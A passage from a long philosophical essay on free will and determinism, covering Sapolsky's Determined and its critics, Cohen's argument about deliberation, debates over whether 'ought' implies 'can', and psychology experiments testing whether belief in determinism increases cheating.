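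Sapolsky thinks that even deliberate self-control needs no free will, and he cites as evidence an experiment that George Ainslie published in 1974. Pigeons could peck a lever at once for a small amount of food or wait and get more, and 95% of them pecked. Ainslie then added a second lever that blocked the first, forcing the bird to wait. About 30% of the pigeons used it. Sapolsky compares them to a recovering alcoholic who stays out of bars because he knows he can't sit in one drinking soda water.

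On this account, societies change in a similar way. Europeans once took epileptic seizures as evidence of witchcraft or possession. Doctors learned what caused them, attitudes shifted, and today few people would want a driver charged with murder if he had a seizure at the wheel and killed someone. Sapolsky expects that as scientists explain more behaviour, people will come to see crime the same way.

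An environmental writer for Resilience (2023) read Sapolsky's *Determined* and wondered whether anybody could organise a mass change of behaviour if people have no free will. Many articles in the field urge readers to change their habits, such as how they use leaf blowers, solar panels and recycling bins. On Sapolsky's account, somebody could organise such a change, because an article is one more circumstance that can change people, though its effect may be weak and cheaper solar panels might do more. But someone has to write the article or bring down the price, and Sapolsky's critics question whether his account allows for such a person.

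### Whether this leaves any agents

In his review of Sapolsky's *Determined* for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, the compatibilist philosopher John Martin Fischer takes Sapolsky to be denying both that we are free and that we are agents. On this reading, we make no genuine decisions, and our moral behaviour changes without our actively choosing to change it.

Sapolsky has invited this reading. In *Determined* he says that a person's decision to pick up a pen is completely out of their control. Why Evolution Is True's *Robert Sapolsky gets interviewed about his new book on free will* (2023) quotes an interview in which he agrees that the interviewer had not really chosen her shirt. In his 2025 reply, however, he accepts that people consciously choose things every day, can usually foresee the results, and often choose without coercion. He denies only that they choose what to want. For example,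 he accepts that you are free to order chocolate ice cream but denies that you freely became a person who would want it.

If the later statement is right, the interviewer did choose her shirt but didn't choose her taste in shirts. It also follows that a person can both choose to change and be changed by circumstance. The woman who saw *Hotel Rwanda*, resolved to read about the genocide and then read three books about it has changed because of her circumstances, and her resolution was one of them. Mill made the same point against Owen.

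Fischer explains why the comparison with epilepsy misleads. Scientists have found that certain causes, such as seizures, remove a person's control over what she does. It doesn't follow that every cause does so, and he calls the inference a hasty generalisation of monumental proportions. The student who gets up early on Saturday to work at the food bank goes back to bed if a friend texts her that it has closed for the day, and hurries if she hears that half the volunteers are ill. Her behaviour and a seizure both have causes in the brain, but only her behaviour responds to reasons. Fischer argues that this responsiveness can survive even if physical causes determine everything she does.

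Sapolsky could answer that she was lucky to have a brain that responds to reasons so well. That is true, and it may affect how much credit she deserves, but it doesn't show that getting out of bed and going to the food bank wasn't her own doing.

People who reject desert as firmly as Sapolsky does can say all this too. Tom Clark, in *What's Wrong With Determinism?* (2023), praises Sapolsky's book but warns against denying that we have local control over our actions. We have it because we are physical beings whose brains more or less control their bodies, even though earlier causes determine how we exercise that control. Clark asks anyone who thinks she could have chosen differently in exactly the same situation why she didn't, and she will cite her reasons. An ability to choose against all of them would make her choice arbitrary, and it is hard to see how that would make it more her own.

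Clark quotes the psychologist Steven Pinker, who describes choosing as a real process in the brain that you can't step outside or leave to run without you, "because it is you". This is probably the best answer to the comparison with digestion. If the minister is the person whose brain is comparing vaccines, there is no separate person standing by while it does so, as there is in the critic's picture. A libertarian who thinks an agent is something more than these processes won't accept this. But chance wouldn't supply that agent either, as Pereboom's disappearing agent argument shows.

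Andrada (2025), in *Agency in a Deterministic World*, grants Sapolsky that there is no free will and looks for agency in his own examples. His book *Determined* describes how politicians and billionaires condition voters by linking certain words with certain social groups until the words alone set off fear. Andrada argues that if some people can deliberately shape others' behaviour by changing their surroundings, then teachers and therapists can too, and individuals can shape their own behaviour in the same way. Odysseus, for example, had himself tied to the mast because he knew he couldn't resist the Sirens' song. Andrada adds that changes to the home can help people with Alzheimer's disease to cope.

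When she asks whether people can alter their own conditioning in this way, Sapolsky answers "Absolutely", and then asks how someone came to be the sort of person who would. The Owenite asks the same question. The answer lies in causes the person didn't control, but that gives them no reason to stop.

Sapolsky's own explanation of why the future is open is less convincing. He writes that the Big Bang didn't settle everything because complicated systems are chaotic and unpredictable, so every moment contains several possible futures for our actions to shape. But a system can be unpredictable and still fully determined, as Hoefer's billiard table is. Sapolsky doesn't need the future to be open, since people can affect a future that is already fixed.

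### Cohen's four cases

The defence of determined agents has so far relied on the fact that their thinking affects what they do. Yishai Cohen, the deliberation-incompatibilist, compares ordinary determinism with manipulation to argue that this isn't enough.

Betty has two buttons in front of her. The left one gives her $1,000, and the right one gives $1,000 to Oxfam. She is in debt and badly wants the money, but she believes that Oxfam would spend it on people far worse off than she is. She also believes that a team of neuroscientists has tossed a coin and will make her slightly more selfish or slightly less selfish while she decides. She doesn't know which. They won't touch her judgement about which button she has most reason to press. Cohen sets out the four possibilities:

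| | She judges it best to give to Oxfam | She judges it best to keep the money |
|---|---|---|
| They make her more selfish | Presses left, keeps the money | Presses left, keeps the money |
| They make her less selfish | Presses right, Oxfam gets it | Presses right, Oxfam gets it |

The argument then goes as follows:

1. Betty meets the openness and efficacy conditions, and her beliefs are consistent.
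2. She still can't rationally deliberate about which button to press, because she believes that the neuroscientists have already settled it.
3. Suppose she believes instead that neuroscientists programmed her at the beginning of her life to press one of the buttons. This makes no relevant difference, so she still can't rationally deliberate.
4. Suppose she believes that her community's training, which finished before she was old enough to resist it, determines which button she will press. Again this makes no relevant difference.
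5. Suppose, finally, that she believes only that the past and the laws of nature determine it, as they determine everything. This makes no relevant difference either.
6. So nobody can rationally deliberate while believing in ordinary determinism.

Cohen supports line 2 with another example, in which Alex is watching a billiards match on television. The player is about to hit the cue ball either left, pocketing one ball, or right, pocketing another. Alex can't rationally deliberate about which ball to allow into the pocket. Cohen generalises this into a principle he calls Causal Influence. If you believe that someone else's act will guarantee either that an event happens or that it doesn't, and that you can't influence that act, then you can't rationally deliberate about whether to allow the event. The principle applies to Betty because she can't influence the coin toss or what the neuroscientists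 do about it.

Caruso rejects line 2. He thinks we should start from the ordinary determinist, who can deliberate, and work backwards through the cases to conclude that the manipulated Betty can too. Alex's case is different because nothing Alex thinks or decides affects what happens to the balls. Betty's decision causes her finger to press the button, whoever or whatever influenced that decision. He proposes that deliberation requires only that the chain of causes pass through the agent and that her action result from her decision.

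Cohen foresaw this reply. He says someone could restrict his principle so that it doesn't apply to a person's own decisions, but he finds the restriction ad hoc and describes the result as a stalemate.

There is an independent reason for the restriction, though. Suppose a statistician has written a report comparing the two vaccines that the minister hasn't opened yet. She can't influence what he wrote, and she knows herself well enough to expect that his figures will settle which order she signs. So his report guarantees which order she signs, much as the player's shot guarantees which ball goes in. Cohen's principle then implies that she can't rationally deliberate about which order to sign, even while she works through the figures. This seems plainly wrong, since working through them is how the report affects her decision.

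But Caruso may be too generous to the manipulated Betty. According to Cohen's table, she presses the same button whatever she judges best. Cohen compares her with Brian, who thinks he should help a friend move furniture after a children's party but suspects that he will be too fed up to do it. Like the millionaire who may give too little to charity, Brian can still deliberate rationally. If he helps seven times in ten when he thinks he should, and once in ten when he thinks he needn't, it is worth his while to think about whether he should. Betty believes she has an even chance of pressing either button whatever she concludes, so she has nothing to gain by thinking about which is better. Her decision does cause her finger to move, as Caruso says, but her judgement has no effect on the decision.

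She meets the efficacy condition only because it concerns what she would do "under normal conditions", and she believes that her conditions aren't normal. Cohen also considers a weaker version, which requires her to believe only that she might act on her judgement, and she can believe that too. A stricter version, requiring her to believe that her judgement makes some difference to what she is likely to do, would rule out her but not the minister.

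So line 2 may be true of Betty, but the argument would still fail at a later step. Cohen says he built the cases so that, as far as Betty believes, they don't differ in what would happen if things were slightly different. If so, then in the last case she also believes she will press the same button whatever she thinks best, and hardly any determinist believes that about herself. If he changes the cases so that her judgement affects which button she presses, the comparison with Alex becomes much weaker.

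Other philosophers look for the difference in the manipulators' intentions. Cohen replies that it would be strange if Betty became able to deliberate just by learning that the neuroscientists were zombies, imaginary beings who behave like us but have no consciousness. He is right about that. Betty needs to know whether her judgement has any effect, and that question arises with a brain tumour as much as with a scientist.

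### Deliberation without desert

Cohen modelled his argument on one by Pereboom about blame. In Pereboom's first case, neuroscientists manipulate Professor Plum into deciding to kill a man called White. Plum doesn't seem to deserve blame, and Pereboom moves through similar cases to ordinary determinism and concludes that Plum doesn't deserve blame there either. Cohen thinks either both arguments succeed or both fail, because blame and rational deliberation involve the same kind of control. If so, Caruso, who accepts Pereboom's argument, would have to give up rational deliberation along with desert.

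Caruso answers by distinguishing the control that deliberation needs from the stronger control that blame needs. He says the stronger kind also requires that the action not trace back to causes beyond the agent's control. Cohen finds it surprising that someone could rationally deliberate about what to do while knowing that what she does isn't up to her.

A sceptic about moral responsibility can reasonably use one kind of control for deliberation and another for praise, because the two raise different questions. When Betty deliberates, she wants to know what each button will do and whether her conclusion will affect which one she presses. Why she cares about Oxfam matters to her then only if it changes those answers. Someone who asks whether she deserves praise is looking back at the action and what led to it, so it is natural to ask about the action's origins. Compatibilists such as Fischer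 think she can deserve praise even if her action was determined, so they don't need two kinds of control.

### What sceptics give up and what they keep

According to Stanford Magazine's *As If You Had a Choice* (2023), Sapolsky thinks nobody should face retribution for what they do or get undue celebration for their heroics, because we are no more responsible for our actions than a defendant with brain damage. He has testified in 13 criminal trials, and in 11 of them the jury convicted the defendant on every charge. Clark ends his review by congratulating Sapolsky on finishing such a huge book, but admits Sapolsky would deny deserving the praise.

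Many people find it hardest to give up the idea that wrongdoers deserve punishment. Anders Breivik murdered 69 people at a summer camp in Norway and received the longest sentence available, 21 years. Pereboom and Sapolsky favour detaining dangerous offenders only while they are a danger, somewhat as a health service quarantines people. Fischer points out that a mass murderer who sincerely repented and posed no further threat would then have to go free at once, and he asks whether we would accept this for Hitler.

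A sceptic could give another reason for keeping him in prison. Ari Belenkiy (2024), in a hostile review of *Determined*, quotes the nineteenth-century German philosopher Arthur Schopenhauer, who also denied free will. Schopenhauer thought that the threat of punishment gives people a motive not to commit crimes, and that the state has to carry out the threat or it will stop working. Someone who doesn't believe in desert can use this reason, because it depends only on the effects of punishment. But it also means making one person suffer to influence others when, on the sceptic's view, nobody deserves to suffer, and some sceptics will dislike that as much as retribution.

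Clark would keep forward-looking responsibility and even some moral anger, because people who never felt any would be easy to cheat. But he hopes that accepting determinism will stop the anger from going further than it needs to.

None of this stops a person from causing good results. If Betty's judgement works normally and she gives the $1,000 to Oxfam, Oxfam can spend it whether or not she deserves credit for giving it. The sceptic may even notice more that needs doing. Dennett once claimed that luck averages out in the long run, and Sapolsky answers with the example of a baby born to a mother addicted to crack. The child does not get a rich family or a good school to make up for this bad luck. She is likely to grow up poor, in a dangerous neighbourhood with an underfunded school. If circumstances like these explain so much of how people turn out, changing them is one of the most useful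 things anyone can do, as Owen thought when he planned his playground. Compatibilists can agree, and many do.

It is less clear whether free will sceptics can say that anyone ought to try to improve the world. Sapolsky writes that he has not believed in free will since adolescence, and that viewing people without judgement has been a "moral imperative" for him, though he admits he hasn't fully lived up to it. Fischer asks how it could be an imperative if, as Sapolsky's theory implies, nobody can be blamed for falling short of it.

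## Whether anyone ought to improve the world if no one could do otherwise

Fischer asked how Sapolsky could call anything a moral imperative if nobody deserves blame for ignoring it. A moral imperative requires someone to act, while a claim that one outcome is better than another does not. An earthquake that kills 10 people is better than one that kills 1,000, but nobody has a duty to make earthquakes milder. A lifeguard does have a duty to go in after a drowning swimmer. If she stays in her chair, the result is bad and she has also failed in her duty. The objection about obligation is that determinism does away with duties like hers. Even if it does, the milder earthquake is still better, because that comparison never depended on what anyone could do.

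### Duties that nobody can break

The basic argument, which Elzein (2020) examines in *Determinism, “Ought” Implies “Can” and Moral Obligation*, has two premises:

1. A person ought to do something only if she can do it.
2. If determinism is true, nobody can do anything other than what they actually do.
3. So if determinism is true, nobody ever ought to do anything other than what they actually do.

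Line 1 is the principle that "ought" implies "can", which philosophers usually trace to Kant. It explains why a paralysed man on the beach has no duty to swim out to a drowning swimmer. Line 2 is the claim that people in a determined world could not have done otherwise.

In Elzein's example, Ada will inherit her uncle's fortune under his current will. His wife has just died, so he is about to change the will in favour of his two small children. He collapses in front of Ada, apparently from a heart attack, and nobody else knows she is there. Suppose she walks away, and earlier causes determined that she would. According to the argument, she had no duty to call an ambulance. His death is still much worse than his recovery would have been.

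If Ada does call, line 3 doesn't rule out her duty to call, because she could call. So the argument is compatible with people having duties in a determined world, but it implies that nobody ever breaks one.

The philosopher Ishtiyaque Haji thinks determinism rules out all duties. In *Obligation Incompatibilism and Blameworthiness* (2021), he combines line 1 with the principle that you ought not to do something exactly when doing it is impermissible. It follows that an act is impermissible only if you can avoid it. Since nobody in a determined world can avoid what they do, he concludes that nothing there is impermissible. And since failing to do an obligatory act is impermissible, he concludes that nothing there is obligatory either.

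The argument has a gap. If Ada calls the ambulance, it could still have been impermissible for her to leave her uncle on the floor, because she avoided doing so. Haji's two principles establish only that nothing people actually do is impermissible, which is already line 3. To conclude more than that, he needs a further principle, that you ought to do something only if you are able not to do it. He has defended that principle elsewhere.

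Elzein finds this principle implausible. She could not bring herself to saw off a healthy child's arms for money, but it would be absurd to infer that she has no duty to refrain. She thinks "ought" implies "can" because it is unreasonable to demand the impossible, but it is not unreasonable to demand what someone is bound to do anyway. Not everyone shares this intuition. In a review of Haji's *Reason's Debt to Freedom*, Pereboom disagrees with Haji on this point but reports that most of a class of 70 undergraduates agreed with Haji.

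Haji also has a theoretical reason for the principle. On one account of obligation, you ought to bring about the best of the possible worlds open to you. The sun rises tomorrow in all of those worlds, including the best one, so you apparently have a duty to make it rise. Haji avoids this result by requiring that you be able to prevent whatever you ought to bring about. Elzein proposes instead that you can have a duty to bring something about only if it depends on your intentions. That rules out a duty to make the sun rise but keeps the duty not to maim children, even for people who could never maim a child.

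### Whether Ada can escape her duty

Given Elzein's conclusion, Ada might still think that she can avoid doing wrong by doing whatever she likes. If she walks away, that proves she could not have called, so she had no duty to call.

Elzein replies that a decent person cares about her duties because she cares about what they protect. In her example, Aisha plans to give blood next month and is choosing where to go on holiday. If she goes to sub-Saharan Africa, she won't be eligible to give blood for at least a year, so she will have no duty to do so. Nobody would expect Aisha to choose Africa for that reason, because people will still need blood. Likewise, Ada's uncle will still need an ambulance even if Ada has no duty to call one. Only someone who hates breaking duties but doesn't care about fulfilling them could gain from escaping a duty this way, and it is hard to imagine such a person.

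Ada also can't use line 3 while she is deciding, because she doesn't yet know which choice determinism has ruled out. Even if she were unsure whether she could call, that would be a poor reason not to try. Elzein imagines a woman in a hospital during a power cut who refuses to press the button for the back-up generator because she has no guarantee that it works.

These replies work better for decisions about the future than for criticism of the past. Suppose a government declined to fund a malaria programme ten years ago. If Elzein's conclusion is right and determinism is true, a campaigner can't truthfully say that the government ought to have funded it. She can still say that thousands of people died who would have lived if it had, and that the same choice is coming up again. This may be all she needs to plan next year's work, but she will have lost something if she also thinks that the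 government wronged those people. Elzein admits that it seems paradoxical for nobody ever to violate a duty, and says that anyone who can't accept this should question one of the premises.

### When only one act is available

Consequentialists, who judge acts by their results, face this trouble too, even though they start from what is better and worse. The standard version of their theory defines an act as right if no other act available to the person would have better consequences. If determinism leaves Ada only one available act, that act is automatically right, because there is no other act to compare it with. So if she leaves her uncle to die, she acts rightly and, for the same reason, also does the worst thing available to her.

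This problem has troubled people in effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence to look for the most effective ways to help others. In a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Bienert and Kamratowski argue that if only one future is possible, nobody can maximise wellbeing. They imagine someone who eats 10 kg of animal products in the first period, 9 kg in the second, and so on down to 1 kg in the tenth, a total of 55 kg. If earlier causes fix every amount, the total is a constant, and you can't minimise a constant. If the person could choose 8 kg instead of 9 kg in the second period, the total could fall to 54 kg. They conclude that effective altruism depends on free will, and that its supporters should fund research into free will.

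But someone trying to minimise suffering doesn't have to change the future. She compares the totals that her options would lead to, as the chess program compares its moves. Eating 8 kg would lead to a total of 54 and eating 9 kg to a total of 55, and 54 is lower whichever amount she ends up eating. Bienert and Kamratowski set compatibilism aside for simplicity, but it offers the most obvious reply to their argument.

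Consequentialists can repair their definition in the same way, by comparing an act with the other acts the person was choosing between, whether or not the past and the laws of nature made those impossible. The health officer was choosing between running a measles campaign and cancelling it. If she had cancelled it, 20 more children would have died, so cancelling would have been wrong.

There is a reason to change the definition even if determinism is false. Pruss (2008), in *Consequentialism and counterfactuals*, points out that the definition depends on what the consequences of an alternative *would in fact* have been. If those consequences depend on chance or on undetermined choices, there may be no such fact. Then no alternative would have had better consequences, and every act again counts as right. Many consequentialists would judge acts by their expected consequences instead, which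 works whether or not determinism is true.

### Moore on what people could have done

The word "can" is a problem in both arguments. G. E. Moore thought it had more than one meaning. In *Ethics* (1912), he observed that he could have walked a mile in twenty minutes that morning but could not have run two miles in five, though he had done neither. Similarly, some steamships can do 20 knots and others can't do more than 15, even when they are all in harbour. Anyone who says that nothing could ever have happened except what did happen seems to be denying these differences.

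Moore suggested that "I could have" often means "I would have, if I had chosen to". He would have walked the mile if he had chosen to, but he would not have run the two miles however hard he tried. Both can be true even if something caused him to stay at home. On this reading, line 2 of the argument is false, because Ada would have called the ambulance if she had chosen to. So she could have called, and she may have broken a duty by not doing so. Consequentialists also have alternatives to compare, since walking away was not the only act available to her.

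The usual objection is that Ada could not have *chosen* to call. Moore answered that she might have chosen to if she had made an effort to get herself to choose it, and that nobody could have known for certain beforehand that she wouldn't. He thought the second fact had some practical importance, because people who are sure they won't do what they ought to do tend not to do it. But at the end of the chapter he still wasn't certain that these facts were enough for free will.

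Phobias raise a more specific difficulty. Haji describes someone whose fear of water is so severe that she can't choose to go in to save a drowning child, though she might succeed if she did. Most people would say that she can't save the child, so Moore's reading makes "can" too easy to satisfy.

A compatibilist can add Fischer's condition that the person's choice must respond to reasons. The woman with the phobia would stay on the beach whatever anyone said to her, while Ada might have picked up the phone if she had heard one of the children in the next room.

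Haji distinguishes a strong "can" from weak ones like Moore's. In the strong sense, you can do otherwise only if your doing otherwise is compatible with exactly the same past and laws of nature. Philosophers have long disagreed about which sense matters for blame, and he expects them to reach the same impasse about obligation. But he thinks the compatibilist's best reply is to adopt a weak "can", because it lets her keep both of his principles.

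The weak reading seems easier to defend for obligation than for blame. "Ought" may imply "can" because it is unreasonable to demand the impossible. Shouting at a paralysed man to swim is unreasonable because nothing he decides will get him into the water, but telling Ada to call an ambulance may well make her call one. Incompatibilists will say that the demand is still unfair to her if earlier causes have already settled that she won't. Elzein grants them the strong "can" for the sake of argument, but she doubts that "ought" implies it.

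### Denying that "ought" implies "can"

Some compatibilists, including Fischer, instead reject line 1 because of a kind of example that the American philosopher Harry Frankfurt introduced in 1969. In Haji's version, Jones steals some pears, unaware that a man called Black will force him to steal them if he shows any sign of holding back. Jones shows none, so Black does nothing. Jones could not have avoided stealing the pears, but he seems as blameworthy as if Black hadn't been there. Fischer infers that Jones ought not to have stolen them, although he was unable to refrain.

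Haji accepts that Jones may be blameworthy but denies that the theft was impermissible. He calls it "amoral", which is hard to believe of an ordinary theft. Pereboom defends a similar separation between blame and obligation. On his view, an "ought" directs a person to do something at a particular time, so it can't apply if she is unable to do it, but a judgement of blame doesn't direct anyone to do anything.

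Experiments on what people ordinarily think haven't settled whether "ought" implies "can". *Is Morality Open to the Free Will Skeptic?* (Morris 2023) describes two sets of experiments in which participants seemed to say that people had obligations they were unable to meet. Kurthy, Lawford-Smith and Sousa argued that ambiguous wording had affected the answers. When they reran one set with clearer wording, the results reversed, and participants mostly agreed that "ought" implies "can", at least when the person hadn't caused her own inability. That exception makes sense, since someone who spends the rent money on a holiday still ought to pay the landlord.

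Rejecting the principle altogether has a serious drawback, because the paralysed man could then have a duty to swim. Someone might instead reject it only for people whose sole obstacle is that the past determined them to do something else. She would agree with Moore about who has which duties, and disagree with him mainly about how to use the word "can".

### Recommending without demanding

Pereboom accepts that "ought" implies "can" and that determinism would leave nobody able to do otherwise. So he distinguishes two uses of "ought". One expresses a demand that a particular person do a particular thing, and he gives this one up if determinism is true. The other says that something would be good. People use "ought" in this second way when they say that Larry, who has had a run of undeserved bad luck, ought to win the lottery, since they don't mean that he has a duty to win.

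Pereboom thinks we can use this weaker "ought" about actions too. Telling someone that she ought to give to charity can mean that her giving would be a good thing and that you recommend it. He calls this the "ought" of axiological recommendation ("axiological" means "to do with value"). It requires only that, as far as the speaker knows, she might give, not that she be able to give in the strong sense. The recommendation can still have been appropriate if it turns out that she was causally determined to keep her money, especially if there was good reason to think it would help motivate her to give.

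This allows a free will sceptic to try to persuade people, including himself. Caruso (2014), summarising Pereboom's position, says that judgements about what is good or bad, along with a forward-looking kind of responsibility, are enough for morality's purposes. Trakakis (2007), in *Whither Morality in a Hard Determinist World?*, thinks Pereboom gives up more than he has to. He argues that a hard determinist can keep all the central moral notions, including obligation and rightness, if she rethinks them somewhat.

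The weaker "ought" raises a problem about rights. In *Free Will Skepticism and Obligation Skepticism*, Nelkin points out that Pereboom justifies detaining dangerous offenders by appeal to a right of self-defence. But if I have a right to something, other people seem to have a duty not to interfere with it. If nobody has duties, it is unclear what my right amounts to. Haji makes the same objection to detaining offenders as a kind of quarantine.

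Nelkin considers a possible defence of rights in a determined world. The last person on Earth might still have a right to life, because if other people existed, they would have a duty not to kill her. Similarly, people in a determined world might have rights because others would have duties if they had the necessary control. Nelkin thinks this depends on whether such control is merely absent or impossible.

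This matters to anyone who wants to improve the world by securing people's rights. With the weaker "ought", an aid worker can say that it would be much better if a hungry family had food, and that governments should send some, meaning that she recommends it. She can't say that the family has a claim on anyone for it. Many people think there is a difference between what a family can claim and what it would be nice for them to have, and recommendations don't express that difference.

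Nelkin also questions whether the difficulty arises only in determined worlds. Pereboom argues that chance gives a person no more control over her decisions. If an obligation requires control over whether you meet it, adding randomness to the brain won't restore obligations. So a sceptic like Pereboom may need the weaker "ought" whatever physicists find out about determinism.

Morris objects that free will sceptics can't redefine "ought" or "wrong" to suit themselves, because they often resist compatibilism by insisting that philosophers should use "free will" and "moral responsibility" roughly as ordinary people do. If a looser "ought" is good enough for people whose actions are determined, he asks, why isn't a looser kind of free will? Pereboom can answer that he isn't passing off a recommendation as an obligation, since he openly distinguishes the two. A sceptic who still feels uncomfortable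 could drop "ought" and say "it would be better if you gave", and the listener would learn as much about the good her gift would do.

### Whether reasons need alternatives too

Haji's claim in *Reason's Debt to Freedom* (2012) would undermine even that advice. He argues that objective reasons for action, which depend on how things really are, require alternatives just as obligations do. On his view, you have a reason to do something only if you can do it, and a reason to refrain from something only if you can do that thing. This includes reasons of self-interest. So if determinism rules out the relevant alternatives, a sick woman who calls a doctor has no reason to call, even though calling will save her life. Haji doesn't say whether the alternatives have to be of the strong kind, so a compatibilist may be able to accept his claim and still hold that people have reasons to act.

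An incompatibilist needs a different reply. Elzein gives the example of a starving person who can't resist eating. Her inability to resist doesn't weaken her reason to eat. Beliefs seem to work the same way, since you can have excellent evidence for something you can't doubt. Robert Lockie, another defender of the view that "ought" implies "able not to", does apply the principle to beliefs. Elzein notes that any argument for determinism would then defeat itself, because determinism would leave nobody with a reason to believe it. Hume allowed this sort of absurdity as evidence against an opinion. But it is evidence against determinism only if we accept Lockie's principle, and the example of the starving person gives us good reason to reject it.

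Pereboom's reply covers reasons for things people may turn out not to do, as well as for things they actually do. Suppose that if he gave money to Oxfam, it would feed hungry people. He doesn't know whether earlier causes have determined him to give, so giving is still open as far as he knows, and he can treat the good it would do as a reason to give. He calls this an objective reason because his gift really would make people better off. The reason doesn't have to come with an obligation, just as a minor reason outweighed by stronger ones doesn't.

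Pereboom says only that he hopes this will work, and that if Haji is right, "we might well be in deep trouble". He seems more worried than he needs to be. Even if Haji insists on using "objective reason" only where there are real alternatives, hungry people would still eat if Pereboom gave and go without if he didn't. Someone who cares about them needs to know only that to decide whether to give.

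### The wager on free will

On the Effective Altruism Forum, a poster who found the case against free will compelling asked how he could be obliged to choose a high-impact career if his actions were all predetermined. One person replied that "ought" makes sense if you add a goal, as in "you ought to do this in order to achieve that". This works for someone who already has the goal, but it can't show that anyone ought to have it. Another suggested reading "you ought to do it" as meaning that the world will be better if you do, and that nobody knows yet whether you will. That is close to Pereboom's recommendation. The original poster agreed that "ought" could be reformulated this way, but still felt that ethics would lose something important.

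In the meantime, he relied on a wager that another participant also recommended. If there is any chance that determinism is false, you should act as though you are free, because you will have done what you ought to do if you are free and lost nothing if you aren't. He remarked that it would be odd if many effective altruists thought there was only about a 10% chance that morality was real and were trying anyway.

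Suppose a gift would do 100 points of good for other people and cost you 15. The wager assumes that the payoffs look like this:

| | People are free | Determinism is true |
|---|---|---|
| Give | 85 | 0 |
| Keep the money | 0 | 0 |

If you think there is a 10% chance that people are free, giving is worth 0.1 × 85, or 8.5 points, and keeping the money is worth nothing, so you should give. The reasoning is valid because whether determinism is true doesn't depend on what you do with your money.

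The mistake is putting zeros on the right, which assumes that nothing matters if determinism is true. None of the arguments about "ought" and "can" shows that. At most, they show that you have no duty to give. The gift would still feed the same people and cost you the same amount, so the top right entry should also be 85. Giving is then 85 points better than keeping the money, however likely determinism is, so you don't need a wager.

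The zeros can also lead to the opposite advice. Suppose a woman believes that helping others counts for nothing unless she is free, but she will miss the money either way. For her, the top right entry is −15. With a 10% chance of freedom, giving is now worth 0.1 × 85 − 0.9 × 15, or −5 points, so she should keep the money. She should give only if she thinks the chance of freedom is more than 15%. She loses nothing under determinism only if her own sacrifice stops mattering along with other people's hunger.

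The zeros may be correct if the table counts only whether she does her duty. But then it leaves out the people she would be feeding, who are probably why she thought she had a duty.

The philosopher Saul Smilansky thinks that most people already have an illusion of free will and that society should preserve it, because learning the truth would endanger morality and much else that people value. Trakakis objects that Smilansky, too, takes this damage for granted. He says we need to work out what hard determinism would do to morality before deciding whether to defend an illusion for morality's sake.

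## Whether belief in determinism makes people try less

Smilansky's fear that the truth would do damage is partly a prediction about how people would behave. Someone can accept every argument for effort in a determined world and still not bother to volunteer at the food bank because she feels the past has already settled everything. Experiments can test whether believing in determinism affects people this way.

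In most of the experiments, researchers give some people a text arguing that free will is an illusion and others a neutral text. They check whether the text changed anyone's beliefs, then compare how the two groups behave. Few of the experiments measure effort directly, and several measure cheating because the first ones did.

### The cheating experiments

The research began with two experiments by the psychologists Vohs and Schooler (2008), in *The Value of Believing in Free Will*. In the first, 30 undergraduates each read one of two passages from a book by the scientist Francis Crick. In one, Crick claims that most scientists now recognise free will as an illusion. The other is about consciousness and doesn't mention free will.

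The students then did 20 sums in their heads. The experimenter told them that a fault in the computer would make each answer appear on the screen unless they pressed the space bar, and asked them to solve the problems honestly. Students who had read the passage against free will reported weaker belief in free will than the others did. They also let the answer appear more often, 14 times out of 20 on average compared with about 10.

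Vohs and Schooler noted that this measure counted students who did nothing as cheating, so the passage may have made people passive rather than dishonest. That is a flaw in a study of cheating, but passivity is what we would expect if belief in determinism makes people try less.

In their second experiment, cheating required an active step. Some of the 122 students spent a minute thinking about each of 15 determinist statements, including one that called people "biological computers" designed by evolution. Others read statements in favour of free will or neutral ones. All of them then took a test that paid a dollar for each correct answer. The experimenter told them to mark their own work, shred it and take their money from an envelope, then left, pretending to have a meeting. Two further groups took the same test, but the experimenter marked it. The students who had read the determinist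 statements and paid themselves ended up with more money than any other group.

Because the students shredded their answers, Vohs and Schooler knew only how much each small group took in total. Their published analysis nevertheless treated 119 people as separate data points. Their corrected manuscript uses 72 data points, and the evidence is weaker. The p-value for differences among the five conditions rises from below 0.01 to 0.068. A p-value is the probability of seeing differences at least this large if the texts had no effect, and psychologists usually want it to be below 0.05. The comparison between the determinist group and the other four still has a p-value of 0.01.

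Vohs and Schooler suggested two explanations. Doubting free will might give people an excuse to do as they like, or it might make them think "why bother?" when they have to resist temptation. Only the second would mean that believing in determinism reduces effort in general. Other researchers soon reported that similar texts made people less helpful, more aggressive, more conformist and less grateful.

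### Attempts to repeat the result

Later studies mostly did not support this result. Embley, Johnson and Giner-Sorolla repeated the first experiment as part of the Open Science Collaboration's rerun of 100 prominent psychology studies, and found no effect on cheating. In four studies, Monroe, Brady and Malle (2016) found that threatening people's belief in free will had no effect on moral behaviour, blame or decisions about punishment. Nadelhoffer, Shepard and colleagues, in *Does encouraging a belief in determinism increase cheating* (2020), ran five studies with between 162 and 982 participants. They mostly failed to reproduce either part of the original finding, and concluded that people's belief in free will is harder to change than earlier work had implied.

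*Many Labs 5*, a project that reran replications whose methods critics had questioned, tested whether the failures could be explained by Crick's difficult prose and an unreliable questionnaire. Of the 621 participants, some got the materials from the earlier replication and others got an easier text and a better questionnaire. The changes made no difference. Across both versions, the text against free will shifted cheating by 0.08 standard deviations (95% confidence interval −0.08 to 0.22), compared with about 0.9 in the original experiment.

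The texts in that project also failed to change what people believed, so the main comparison can't show what would happen if people stopped believing in free will. But the researchers also compared participants by the beliefs they already reported, and those with weaker belief in free will were no more likely to cheat.

### Combining the experiments

Genschow, Cracco and colleagues (2022), including Schooler from the original study, combined 145 experiments, 95 of them unpublished, in *Manipulating Belief in Free Will and Its Downstream Consequences*. On average, the texts changed beliefs slightly, lowering belief in free will by 0.29 standard deviations and raising belief in determinism by 0.17. A fall of 0.29 means that the average reader of a text against free will believed in it less strongly than about 61% of the comparison group. The effect was larger when people summarised the text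 straight after reading it, and it faded during the session.

The effects on behaviour were less clear. The table gives them in standard deviations, and a positive number means participants showed more of the behaviour after reading a text against free will.

| Behaviour | Experiments | Average effect (95% interval) | Published only | Unpublished only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antisocial behaviour | 23 | 0.33 (0.11 to 0.55) | 0.50 | 0.15 |
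| Cheating | 8 | 0.39 (−0.12 to 0.91) | 0.69 | 0.23 |
| Conformity | 6 | 0.26 (−0.16 to 0.68) | 0.90 | 0.04 |
| Punishing others | 9 | −0.15 (−0.36 to 0.07) | −0.23 | −0.10 |

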